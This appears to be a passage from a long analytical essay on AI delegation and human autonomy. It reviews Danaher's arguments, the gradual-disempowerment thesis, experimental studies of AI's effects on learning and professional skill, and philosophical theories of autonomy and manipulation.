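The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people may not use the time that way. If relying on software weakens the mind in general, they will be less able to use the attention it frees. Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at the tasks they hand over, but replies that Carr must show that the damage either spreads well beyond those tasks or destroys something especially valuable.

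His own example is a budgeting service from his bank. He found tracking his spending mind-numbing and had failed at it several times. Now the bank's software sorts his payments and suggests savings. He no longer tries to keep count in his head and may have lost some skill at it, but that skill was of little use to him, and he now saves more money each month.

Delegation may help most where people have little attention to spare. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that a shortage of money or time takes up so much thought that people do worse at other mental tasks. An assistant that handled bills and forms could give a poor family some relief, while a warning to think for oneself is of little use to someone preoccupied with paying the rent.

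Danaher admits that people who rely on a network of tools will suffer if they lose access to it. But he thinks that total disconnection is rare, so the effort of staying in practice may be wasted. The insurance example allows a rough check. Suppose the woman could keep her accuracy at 80% by judging one claim in ten herself. While the system works, she gets 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 80 = 84.5% right, half a point less than if she delegated everything. When it is down, she gets 80% right instead of 68%. If p is the share of time it is down, practice pays when

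12p > 0.5(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 4%, or about 15 days a year. Most commercial services do better than that, so on average accuracy Danaher is right. The calculation leaves out the bad update, though, and it treats all days alike. An insurer might gladly give up half a point in ordinary weeks to have competent staff in the week after a flood.

Danaher makes an exception for tasks that people value for their own sake, which for him include reading philosophy. He also takes seriously the philosopher Evan Selinger's argument that some messages matter because the sender was thinking of the other person while writing. A letter refusing a brother money in a bad year is probably one of these, while a text to say that one has arrived safely matters only for the information it gives. Danaher advises against using AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the practical gain is small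 and the loss of skill is likely to be widespread.

### Where the comparison with experts fails

An accountant knows little about her client's life beyond taxes, and if she makes a mistake or retires, the client's doctor carries on as before. A general AI assistant can do the work of both, so one fault can affect every part of a person's life at once. Suppose someone has four separate advisers, each independently unavailable on a random 1% of days. All four will be unavailable together on one day in 100 million. If all the advice comes from one company with the same record, it will be unavailable on one day in 100.

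People with several advisers also have to reconcile the advice themselves. If a doctor tells the woman to work less and an accountant tells her to earn more, she has to weigh her health against her savings. An assistant that advises on both can settle the conflict itself and give her a single plan. This is probably the most important difference, because weighing one part of life against another is a large part of running one's own life.

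Fees and delays also make people consider whether to delegate at all. An accountant charges for advice and takes a few days to reply, so people consult one only when it seems worth the trouble. A chatbot answers at once and costs nothing extra, which removes that reason to stop and think.

Danaher considers the danger that a few companies will control the assistants. He answers that the Church once had at least as much influence over people's choices, that a few well-known companies are easier to hold to account, and that users can pick smaller, specialised tools. The comparison with the Church isn't very reassuring, since he describes its influence as pervasive and highly restrictive. Companies can be held to account only after someone notices a problem, and most people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete assistant thought its suggestions were balanced.

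His point about choice is stronger. The woman could use one company's assistant for money and another's for letters, and ask both about anything important. That would restore some of the independence separate experts have. But she would have to keep wondering which assistant to ask, which is the habit people lose in generalised delegation.

### Agents that buy and write

In 2018, Danaher wrote that AI assistants mainly replaced mental effort, because people still chose whether to act on a recommendation. Personal agents now also act on the user's behalf. Once a user has connected her mail and a payment card, an agent can answer messages and buy things without waiting for a request each time.

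Danaher's closest example is a robot vacuum cleaner. If his partner asks whether he has done the vacuuming and he proudly says yes, he misleads her, because all he did was buy the robot and use it. This hardly matters for vacuuming, but an AI agent could leave the woman just as little involved in lending money to her brother or giving him a birthday present.

An agent can also create functional dependence without any loss of skill. After a year, a user may be as good at budgeting as ever but not know which subscriptions she pays for, why her insurance changed or what she has promised her cousin. If the agent stopped working, she would lack facts about her own affairs. Practice wouldn't help, but a clear record of the agent's actions would if she read it.

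Convenience also favours a single supplier. An agent with access to a person's calendar, mail and bank account can arrange a trip that three separate tools would get wrong. The more accounts the person connects, the more useful the agent becomes and the harder it is to replace.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people as a whole could lose influence if companies and governments delegate in the same way, even if each person kept every skill. They think humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power or anyone planning the loss.

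They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people take it up and pass it on. That need gives people power, since they can strike, stop buying or refuse to cooperate. As AI becomes able to do these jobs more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it in place of people, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. Institutions then need people less, so people have less power to object.

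Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to wage earners, and the companies can use their wealth to influence its laws. People might keep the right to vote, but their votes could have less and less effect.

On this argument, people could lose bargaining power even if they stayed capable and hardworking. A nation of excellent accountants has no bargaining power if nobody needs accountants. Generalised delegation would make things worse by leaving fewer people able to notice the loss or inclined to act on it.

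A sceptic can point out that institutions often look after people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work. But pensioners vote, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work was needed. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many of their governments need little from their citizens and are not very accountable to them, as we would expect if the argument is right. Norway is an exception, and it had a strong democracy before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage if they are established beforehand, though no country has yet tested this with AI.

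### How experts rate the loss of agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. One of the risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI, as well as AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results include people becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

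The experts didn't place lost agency among the five most severe risks, but they thought it could be catastrophic by 2030. Even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Lost agency was not one of those five, so their estimate for it is between 5% and 10%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, notes that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

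These numbers are less dramatic than they sound. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy, but it could also mean a financial loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Because the definition of the risk combines personal enfeeblement with a wider loss of control, an expert could have had either in mind. One expert explained an estimate of 10% without precautions and 5% with them by citing gradual disempowerment.

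The experts rated overreliance on AI as a separate risk. It ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest the severity scale may have missed some of what worried the experts. That seems likely, because the scale was built around deaths, money and rights, and has no obvious place for harms such as a person losing the ability to write to her brother.

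The experts also disagreed about who should prevent the loss of agency. One held users primarily responsible and thought they needed to learn to think critically when they delegate. Another blamed the developers, whose designs determine how much users can decide. The advice to users makes sense for someone who could write her own letters and never tries, but it doesn't help someone whose bank accepts requests only through an assistant.

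## Does using AI weaken independent judgement? The evidence

A fair test of whether AI weakens people's judgement needs a comparison group, because skills change over a few months with or without AI. It must measure how people perform without AI, since a score earned with a chatbot's help shows only what the two can do together. It must also last long enough for any effect to build up and for people to readjust to working without the tool. Very few studies meet all these conditions.

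Testing whether AI weakens independent judgement requires measuring how people perform without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 75 randomly chosen students got an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had the system, they scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, they scored 2.47 points lower after an adjustment for an earlier exam, with a margin of error from −5.60 to 0.66. From the homework alone, the system would have seemed to be teaching them something. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in Igor Chirikov's study of 319 courses. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, and the rise came from homework, not exams.

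The claim that AI weakens thinking can also mean that people make less effort while they use AI, that they learn less from the task, or that they lose an ability they already had. If the woman from the loan example has a chatbot add up her bills, she makes less effort and may learn less about where her money goes, but she hasn't necessarily forgotten how to add.

### Less effort during the task

Like most tools, AI can be expected to save effort. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recorded programmers' screens and found that those with an AI assistant spent less time actively coding. Shaw and Nave found that people solving puzzles often adopted a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny, which is also consistent with saving effort.

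The best-known study of effort is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Activity in different parts of the brain was least connected in the ChatGPT group. That fits with less effort but doesn't show damage, since copying a paragraph also takes less thought than composing one. The more alarming idea is that people build up a "cognitive debt" that persists when they write alone. This depends on a final session that only 18 of the 54 attended, and only some of those switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, while the others did the reverse. Critics have published a comment questioning the sample size and the analysis of the brain recordings.

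Surveys also link trust in AI, and heavier use of it, to less critical thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked 319 people who work mainly with information how they used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. In 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues found that, among 299 students, those who trusted AI more had less reflective habits. In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, which he measured largely by asking about their own habits.

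These surveys can't show that AI caused the difference, because people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone. Of 200 people, half enjoy hard problems and would score 70 on a test of critical thinking, and the other half don't and would score 50. If 30 of the first hundred and 70 of the second use AI heavily, heavy users will average 56 and light users 64. A survey would find heavy users eight points worse at thinking, although AI had done nothing to them. (The numbers are invented, but Shaw and Nave did find that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted wrong answers more.)

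People's reports of how much they think are also a poor measure of how well they think. When Marcoccia and colleagues' AI misled people about films, their answers got worse while their confidence rose sharply. People who misjudge a single answer that badly are unlikely to judge their critical thinking in general reliably. And a worker who says she thinks less about routine emails since she got an AI assistant may be right and have lost nothing, if she now thinks about something harder instead.

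AI reduces effort in many tasks. Of the three claims, this is the best supported and the least worrying, because effort matters mainly for helping people learn and catch mistakes.

### Less learning from the task

To test learning directly, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

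The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings to see how the AI group had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
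| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as people without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But these groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. People also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

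The experiment took about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show how much either group would have remembered a month later. Participants were also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to delegate that people don't have in every job. The pilot studies show how hard it is to keep a comparison group from using AI. In the first, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment site and recorded everyone's screen.

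Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three larger experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people a series of problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem by clicking a button.

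| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

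Giving up explains only part of the gap. Excluding skipped problems, the AI group still solved a smaller share, 71% against 83% in the first experiment, 79% against 83% in the second and 83% against 90% in the third. If anything, this comparison favours the AI group, because people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They went on to solve 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who had ignored the AI. Those who ignored the AI also did much better than the comparison group's 77%. An AI they never used can't have improved their fractions, so they must have differed from the others to begin with, even though the test at the start hadn't shown it. The results therefore don't prove that taking answers is harmful and asking for hints is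 harmless. It is safer to compare the whole AI group with the comparison group, because people were randomly assigned to them. The average gap was 6 points. If the whole gap fell on the people who took answers, it would be about 10 points for them (6 / 0.61).

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the result could also reflect a difference in practice. The comparison group had just practised 11 fraction problems, while much of the AI group had spent the same time copying answers. Some of the AI group may also have been irritated when the sidebar disappeared, and since nobody lost money for a wrong answer, they had little reason to keep trying. All of this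 happened within about 15 minutes, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

Researchers have also studied this in schools over longer periods. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reported an early result from high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A second version of the tool, which gave hints instead of answers, mostly avoided the harm.

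Later trials of AI tutors had conflicting results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports gains among secondary-school students in Sierra Leone, and Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports small gains in Tennessee. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues found that university students learned more when their own instructors designed the AI tools. But in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), a trial across 30 instructors at an American university, access to an AI tutor lowered students' final grades.

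| Trial | Sample | Duration | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 per year |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Full terms | +0.32 |
| *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Course sections of 30 instructors | One course | −0.37 |

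In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons and students worked on them in pairs with Google's chatbot Gemini. About 76% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and only 2% gave solutions. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The average gain would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. But it went mostly to students already good at mathematics, and someone who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.258 − 0.195). The comparison classes had their normal lessons, so part of the gain may come from the new lesson format and not from Gemini.

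The Tennessee trial is the longest of the four, but it provides little evidence about AI because the students hardly used the AI tutor. They practised on the website Khan Academy, where the tutor, Khanmigo, refuses to give answers. The median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains are about what Khan Academy produces without a chatbot.

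Li and colleagues used supervised exams, usually on paper, and compared each course with its own earlier results. Most instructors set up their tools so that students had to attempt a problem before getting an answer. The margin of error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Students in the comparison courses could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home. If so, the trial compares a tool built for the course with whatever students find for themselves, and doesn't show how either compares with using no AI.

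The fall in grades at the American university is larger than any of these gains. Evidently, a tutor can do harm even when it is part of a course.

AI may help learning when it gets students to do more of the exercise and hurt when it does the exercise for them. That would explain most of the pattern, but one experiment doesn't fit that explanation well. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports on 334 university students who prepared for an exam with money at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own, so making people struggle before they get help isn't always better for them.

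The effect of AI on learning also depends on what a student would otherwise use. *StudentBench* (2026) found that people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. For someone who can't afford a human tutor, an AI tutor is a large improvement on a textbook. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI gives them answers, but no good evidence that AI makes people learn less in general.

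### Losing an ability already held

None of these experiments shows anyone losing an established skill. The programmers had never used Trio, and most students were still learning the material. To test for skill loss, we need to study people who were already good at something and then worked with AI for a while.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the medical literature for evidence on this question and found one direct study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. Doctors there had begun using software that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in these unaided examinations and in those done before the software arrived.

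In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points), which is about 21% of the original rate. Press reports of "6%" and "20%" describe the same result.

This number is worrying because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. Sánchez points out that the change may have come from differences between the patients in the two periods, the season, or some general trend. Three months is also a short period.

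A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

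Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who rely on an on-screen marker may be less watchful on days without it, and may become watchful again once the software is gone for good. If that is right, the Polish study measured the effect of a habit rather than a loss of skill, though patients examined in those months would still have been worse off.

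But the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 millimetres. Such software helps most with small growths, so doctors could have become worse at finding those without affecting the count. And the software hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results (they found polyps in 26.7% of examinations while using it). Perhaps they paid little attention to it and so had no reason to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice over the same two years, which could hide a loss.

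Learning with the software may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with it did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six doctors, and used existing records instead of assigning the doctors to groups.

So the claim that AI destroys skills people already have has the weakest support of the three, with one study for it and one against it, both flawed. We also don't know how often the feedback loop between lost skill and further delegation starts. A proper test would randomly assign experienced workers to several months with or without AI, then test everyone unaided, immediately and again some weeks later. It would be expensive, and employers might object to half their staff working without AI.

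### If the tool stays

Even a real loss of skill may not matter. Few people can still find a square root by hand, and hardly anyone misses being able to. The same could be true of spotting adenomas without software, if the software is always available.

The figures from colonoscopy allow a rough check. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. Suppose doctors gain that much whenever the software is on and lose the Polish 6 points whenever it is off. If x is the share of examinations without it, patients come out ahead as long as

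14.4(1 − x) > 6x

which holds until about 70% of examinations are unaided. On these numbers, it would be odd to refuse the software in order to keep doctors sharp. Breast screening gives an even better argument for the tool. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the work of reading the images by 44%. But the calculation depends on the gain. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from their software, so for them any loss at all would be too much.

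The argument also fails for skills that people need to learn other skills. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who never understood fractions will have trouble with algebra. Similarly, a young programmer who never learns to debug will probably have trouble later when deciding how a large system should fit together. The argument also fails for questions of value, such as whether to lend a brother money, where people need reasons of their own. No experiment has yet tested whether AI use weakens people's judgement about such questions.

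It fails most clearly for the skill of checking the tool. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

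When the suggestions were right, beginners did almost as well as experts. The difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, which is when a hospital needs that skill. A manager who saw only the results for correct suggestions might well conclude that experience no longer mattered. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often radiologists would face wrong suggestions in a clinic. But they don't obviously exaggerate how much a radiologist's own skill helps when a suggestion is wrong.

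Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. Training in the use of AI may not prevent such mistakes either. In another trial, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned worse when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we don't know whether the course helped.

A doctor can check software that draws a box around a spot on the bowel wall by looking at the spot, but checking a chatbot's fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this difficulty in checking could explain the results of a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the doctors may just have been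 bad at asking GPT-4 questions. But if it is right, people who stop practising a kind of reasoning will also lose the means to tell when an AI has got it wrong, and will have trouble telling when it is right and they should defer to it. The programmers' results are a bad sign because AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, which is also how people find mistakes in code that an AI has written.

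Other failures are beyond any one person's skill to catch. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice error rates like these, so someone has to review the records of many patients to find them.

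## When steering takes away autonomy

Steering changes some choices, but it is a separate question whether a steered choice is less autonomous. People who think it is usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. A choice is autonomous only if it comes from values and reasoning that are the person's own.
2. AI steering can alter a person's values or reasoning by a process she doesn't notice or wouldn't endorse.
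3. So when she chooses in this way, her choice is not autonomous.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that values and reasoning altered by such a process are no longer the person's own, which is the controversial part. Failing to notice the process can't be enough to make this true. A man who grew up among singers may never have noticed how he came to love singing, yet hardly anyone would say the love isn't his. If unnoticed influence always disqualified a value, almost no adult would have values of their own. The argument is stronger if it covers only processes that the person wouldn't endorse, but then it applies to fewer cases, and its defenders have to explain what endorsing a process involves.

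### Four theories of what makes a choice one's own

European regulations often mention autonomy, but *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) finds no agreement on what the word means beyond a capacity for self-determination. Philosophers have tried to explain that capacity in terms of four things: a person's attitude to her desires, the history of those desires, her response to reasons, and her relations with other people.

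The first approach, the hierarchical theory, comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires about what to do, and also desires about those desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that actually leads her to act, and a second-order volition as her wish that a particular desire be her will. Wanting to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. In an example from *Frankfurt's Theory*, a psychologist who treats addicts wants to feel the craving for a drug so that she can understand her patients, but she doesn't want to act on it.

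Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes he wouldn't act on the craving. When he takes the drug, a force that isn't his own moves him. Someone who scrolls through a feed at two in the morning while wishing she would stop is in a milder version of his position. On Frankfurt's theory, she acts freely if she is happy to be up scrolling.

Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy has a similar structure to Frankfurt's account of free will. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. He adds the condition that nobody may subvert the reflection itself. A feed that can make someone want to scroll might also make her glad that she wants to, and without this condition the theory could still count her as autonomous. But the condition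 brings back the original problem, because we need to know which influences subvert reflection and which improve it.

John Christman instead looks at how a desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argues that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her acceptance must not come from anything that inhibits reflection, and she must be minimally rational and not deceiving herself. The man who loves singing easily meets these conditions. On Christman's theory, a desire that someone would have resisted is not fully hers, which supplies the assumption missing from the argument about AI steering.

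Bob is a harder case for the theory. A video recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and he is grateful for it. Christman can discount that gratitude if the videos also taught Bob to distrust anyone who questions them. But if Bob can still reflect perfectly well and likes how he got his new tastes, then they are his own under the theory, even if other people regret them.

Reasons-responsive theories ask what the person would have done if the facts had been different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), as a theory of moral responsibility. Roughly, the process behind an action must regularly recognise good reasons to act otherwise and be able to act on them. If we borrow the test for autonomy, we can ask whether the woman who refused her brother would have lent him the money for an urgent operation. If she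 would have tapped "Sorry, I can't" whatever he wrote, her refusal had little to do with her judgement. The weak point is that someone with planted values can respond very sensibly to the reasons those values give her. (Fischer and Ravizza also require the process to be the person's own, which lets history back in.)

All of these theories examine one person at a time. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited *Relational Autonomy* (2000), point out that people learn to govern themselves through relationships, which can also prevent them from doing so. Milder relational theories treat other people as causes that help or hinder autonomy, while stronger ones define autonomy partly by a person's social position or the content of her values. Stoljar argues in that book that a woman who acts on oppressive ideas about femininity may pass the other tests without being autonomous. Mackenzie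 puts more weight on whether a person trusts her own judgement and sees herself as entitled to decide.

Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* applies this way of thinking to chatbots. People form a picture of themselves partly from how others respond to them, such as by laughing at their jokes or calling them stubborn, and an AI companion can now play that role. A drawback of the stronger relational theories is that they let a philosopher tell a thoughtful woman that her considered choice isn't really hers, which is uncomfortable for a theory of autonomy.

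### Persuasion, coercion, nudges and manipulation

The second premise needs an account of which influences interfere with reasoning. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a detailed one in *Online Manipulation*. They imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her staff to work late in summer. She might argue that they would earn more commission because shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, or she might offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because she appeals openly to the staff's own aims and they can say no.

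A manager who threatens to sack anyone who goes home coerces her staff, since she leaves them no acceptable alternative to staying. If she has no power to sack them, she manipulates them, because their decision rests on a false belief about their options.

*Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* finds the common view of manipulation, as a midpoint between persuasion and coercion, inadequate for digital influence. Susser and colleagues also see a difference in kind between coercion and manipulation. Coercion removes options but leaves judgement intact, because a person has to understand a threat to give in to it, whereas manipulation interferes with the judgement itself. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which means deliberately influencing a person's beliefs, desires or emotions without her awareness. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online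 manipulation more narrowly, as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making.

Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. It described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook called the report misleading.

Hidden influence can be truthful and even helpful. Susser and colleagues describe a person who loves martinis, agrees that she shouldn't drink tonight and worries about her weight. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. By her own standards she decided well, but she would probably feel manipulated if she found out. If other friends wave martinis in front of her, she may decide badly, but she knows what they are doing and the decision is hers.

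On this account, a nudge is manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can specify what must be visible. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that people can easily guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to switch to alcohol. By this test, the reply buttons under the brother's message are not a hidden influence, since anyone can see that they save typing, but they would be if a bank had paid for "Sorry, I can't" to come first.

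But much AI steering is not deliberate, and Susser and colleagues think that accidental influences probably don't undermine a person's sense that a decision is hers. Nobody meant to hide the brother's lost job when the woman's mail summary left it out, so by their definition she wasn't manipulated. Yet her reasoning about the loan went as wrong as if somebody had planned the omission, and she would object to the summary just as strongly if she knew. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at all influence that isn't accidental, which could include recommenders and generative AI. Whether the influence counts as manipulation hardly matters for the autonomy argument, because the second premise requires only a process that she wouldn't endorse.

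### Manipulation that people can see

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation needn't be hidden. He borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Klenk thinks this is manipulation even if Janice and her father both know what he is doing. In Klenk's own example, Zaire works in online marketing and doesn't plan to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her decision.

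Susser and colleagues reply to cases like Janice's by arguing that a person who knows about the pressure and can't resist it has been coerced. If she could resist but doesn't, they say, she has been moved by bad reasons, but the choice is still her own.

This reply overlooks influences that are neither coercion nor reasons. Nobody coerces Zaire, and a long run of pram advertisements isn't a reason, good or bad, to have a child. The reply also assumes that people who become conscious of an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The autocomplete experiments count against that assumption, since people who had been told about the assistant's bias still shifted their opinions just as much.

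Klenk's second objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim sees through it, so whether a salesman manipulates depends on how alert his customer is. Lawmakers might then conclude that they should educate customers and leave salesmen alone. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recommending that critics examine practices. Critics can then ask whether a company tried to conceal its influence, exploit weaknesses and target individuals, without proving that it succeeded with anyone in particular.

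In Klenk's definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons they may have for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because manipulators can plan very carefully.

The definition fits engagement-driven feeds well. If a company ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies, and doesn't care whether they give readers any reason to spend the evening there, it manipulates them in Klenk's sense, even if it has published its code, as X has. But the definition also covers parents who distract a toddler from a tantrum, and Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation too. He can accept these cases because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But on his definition, we can't conclude that someone lost autonomy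 just because they were manipulated, so we still need one of the four theories to decide that.

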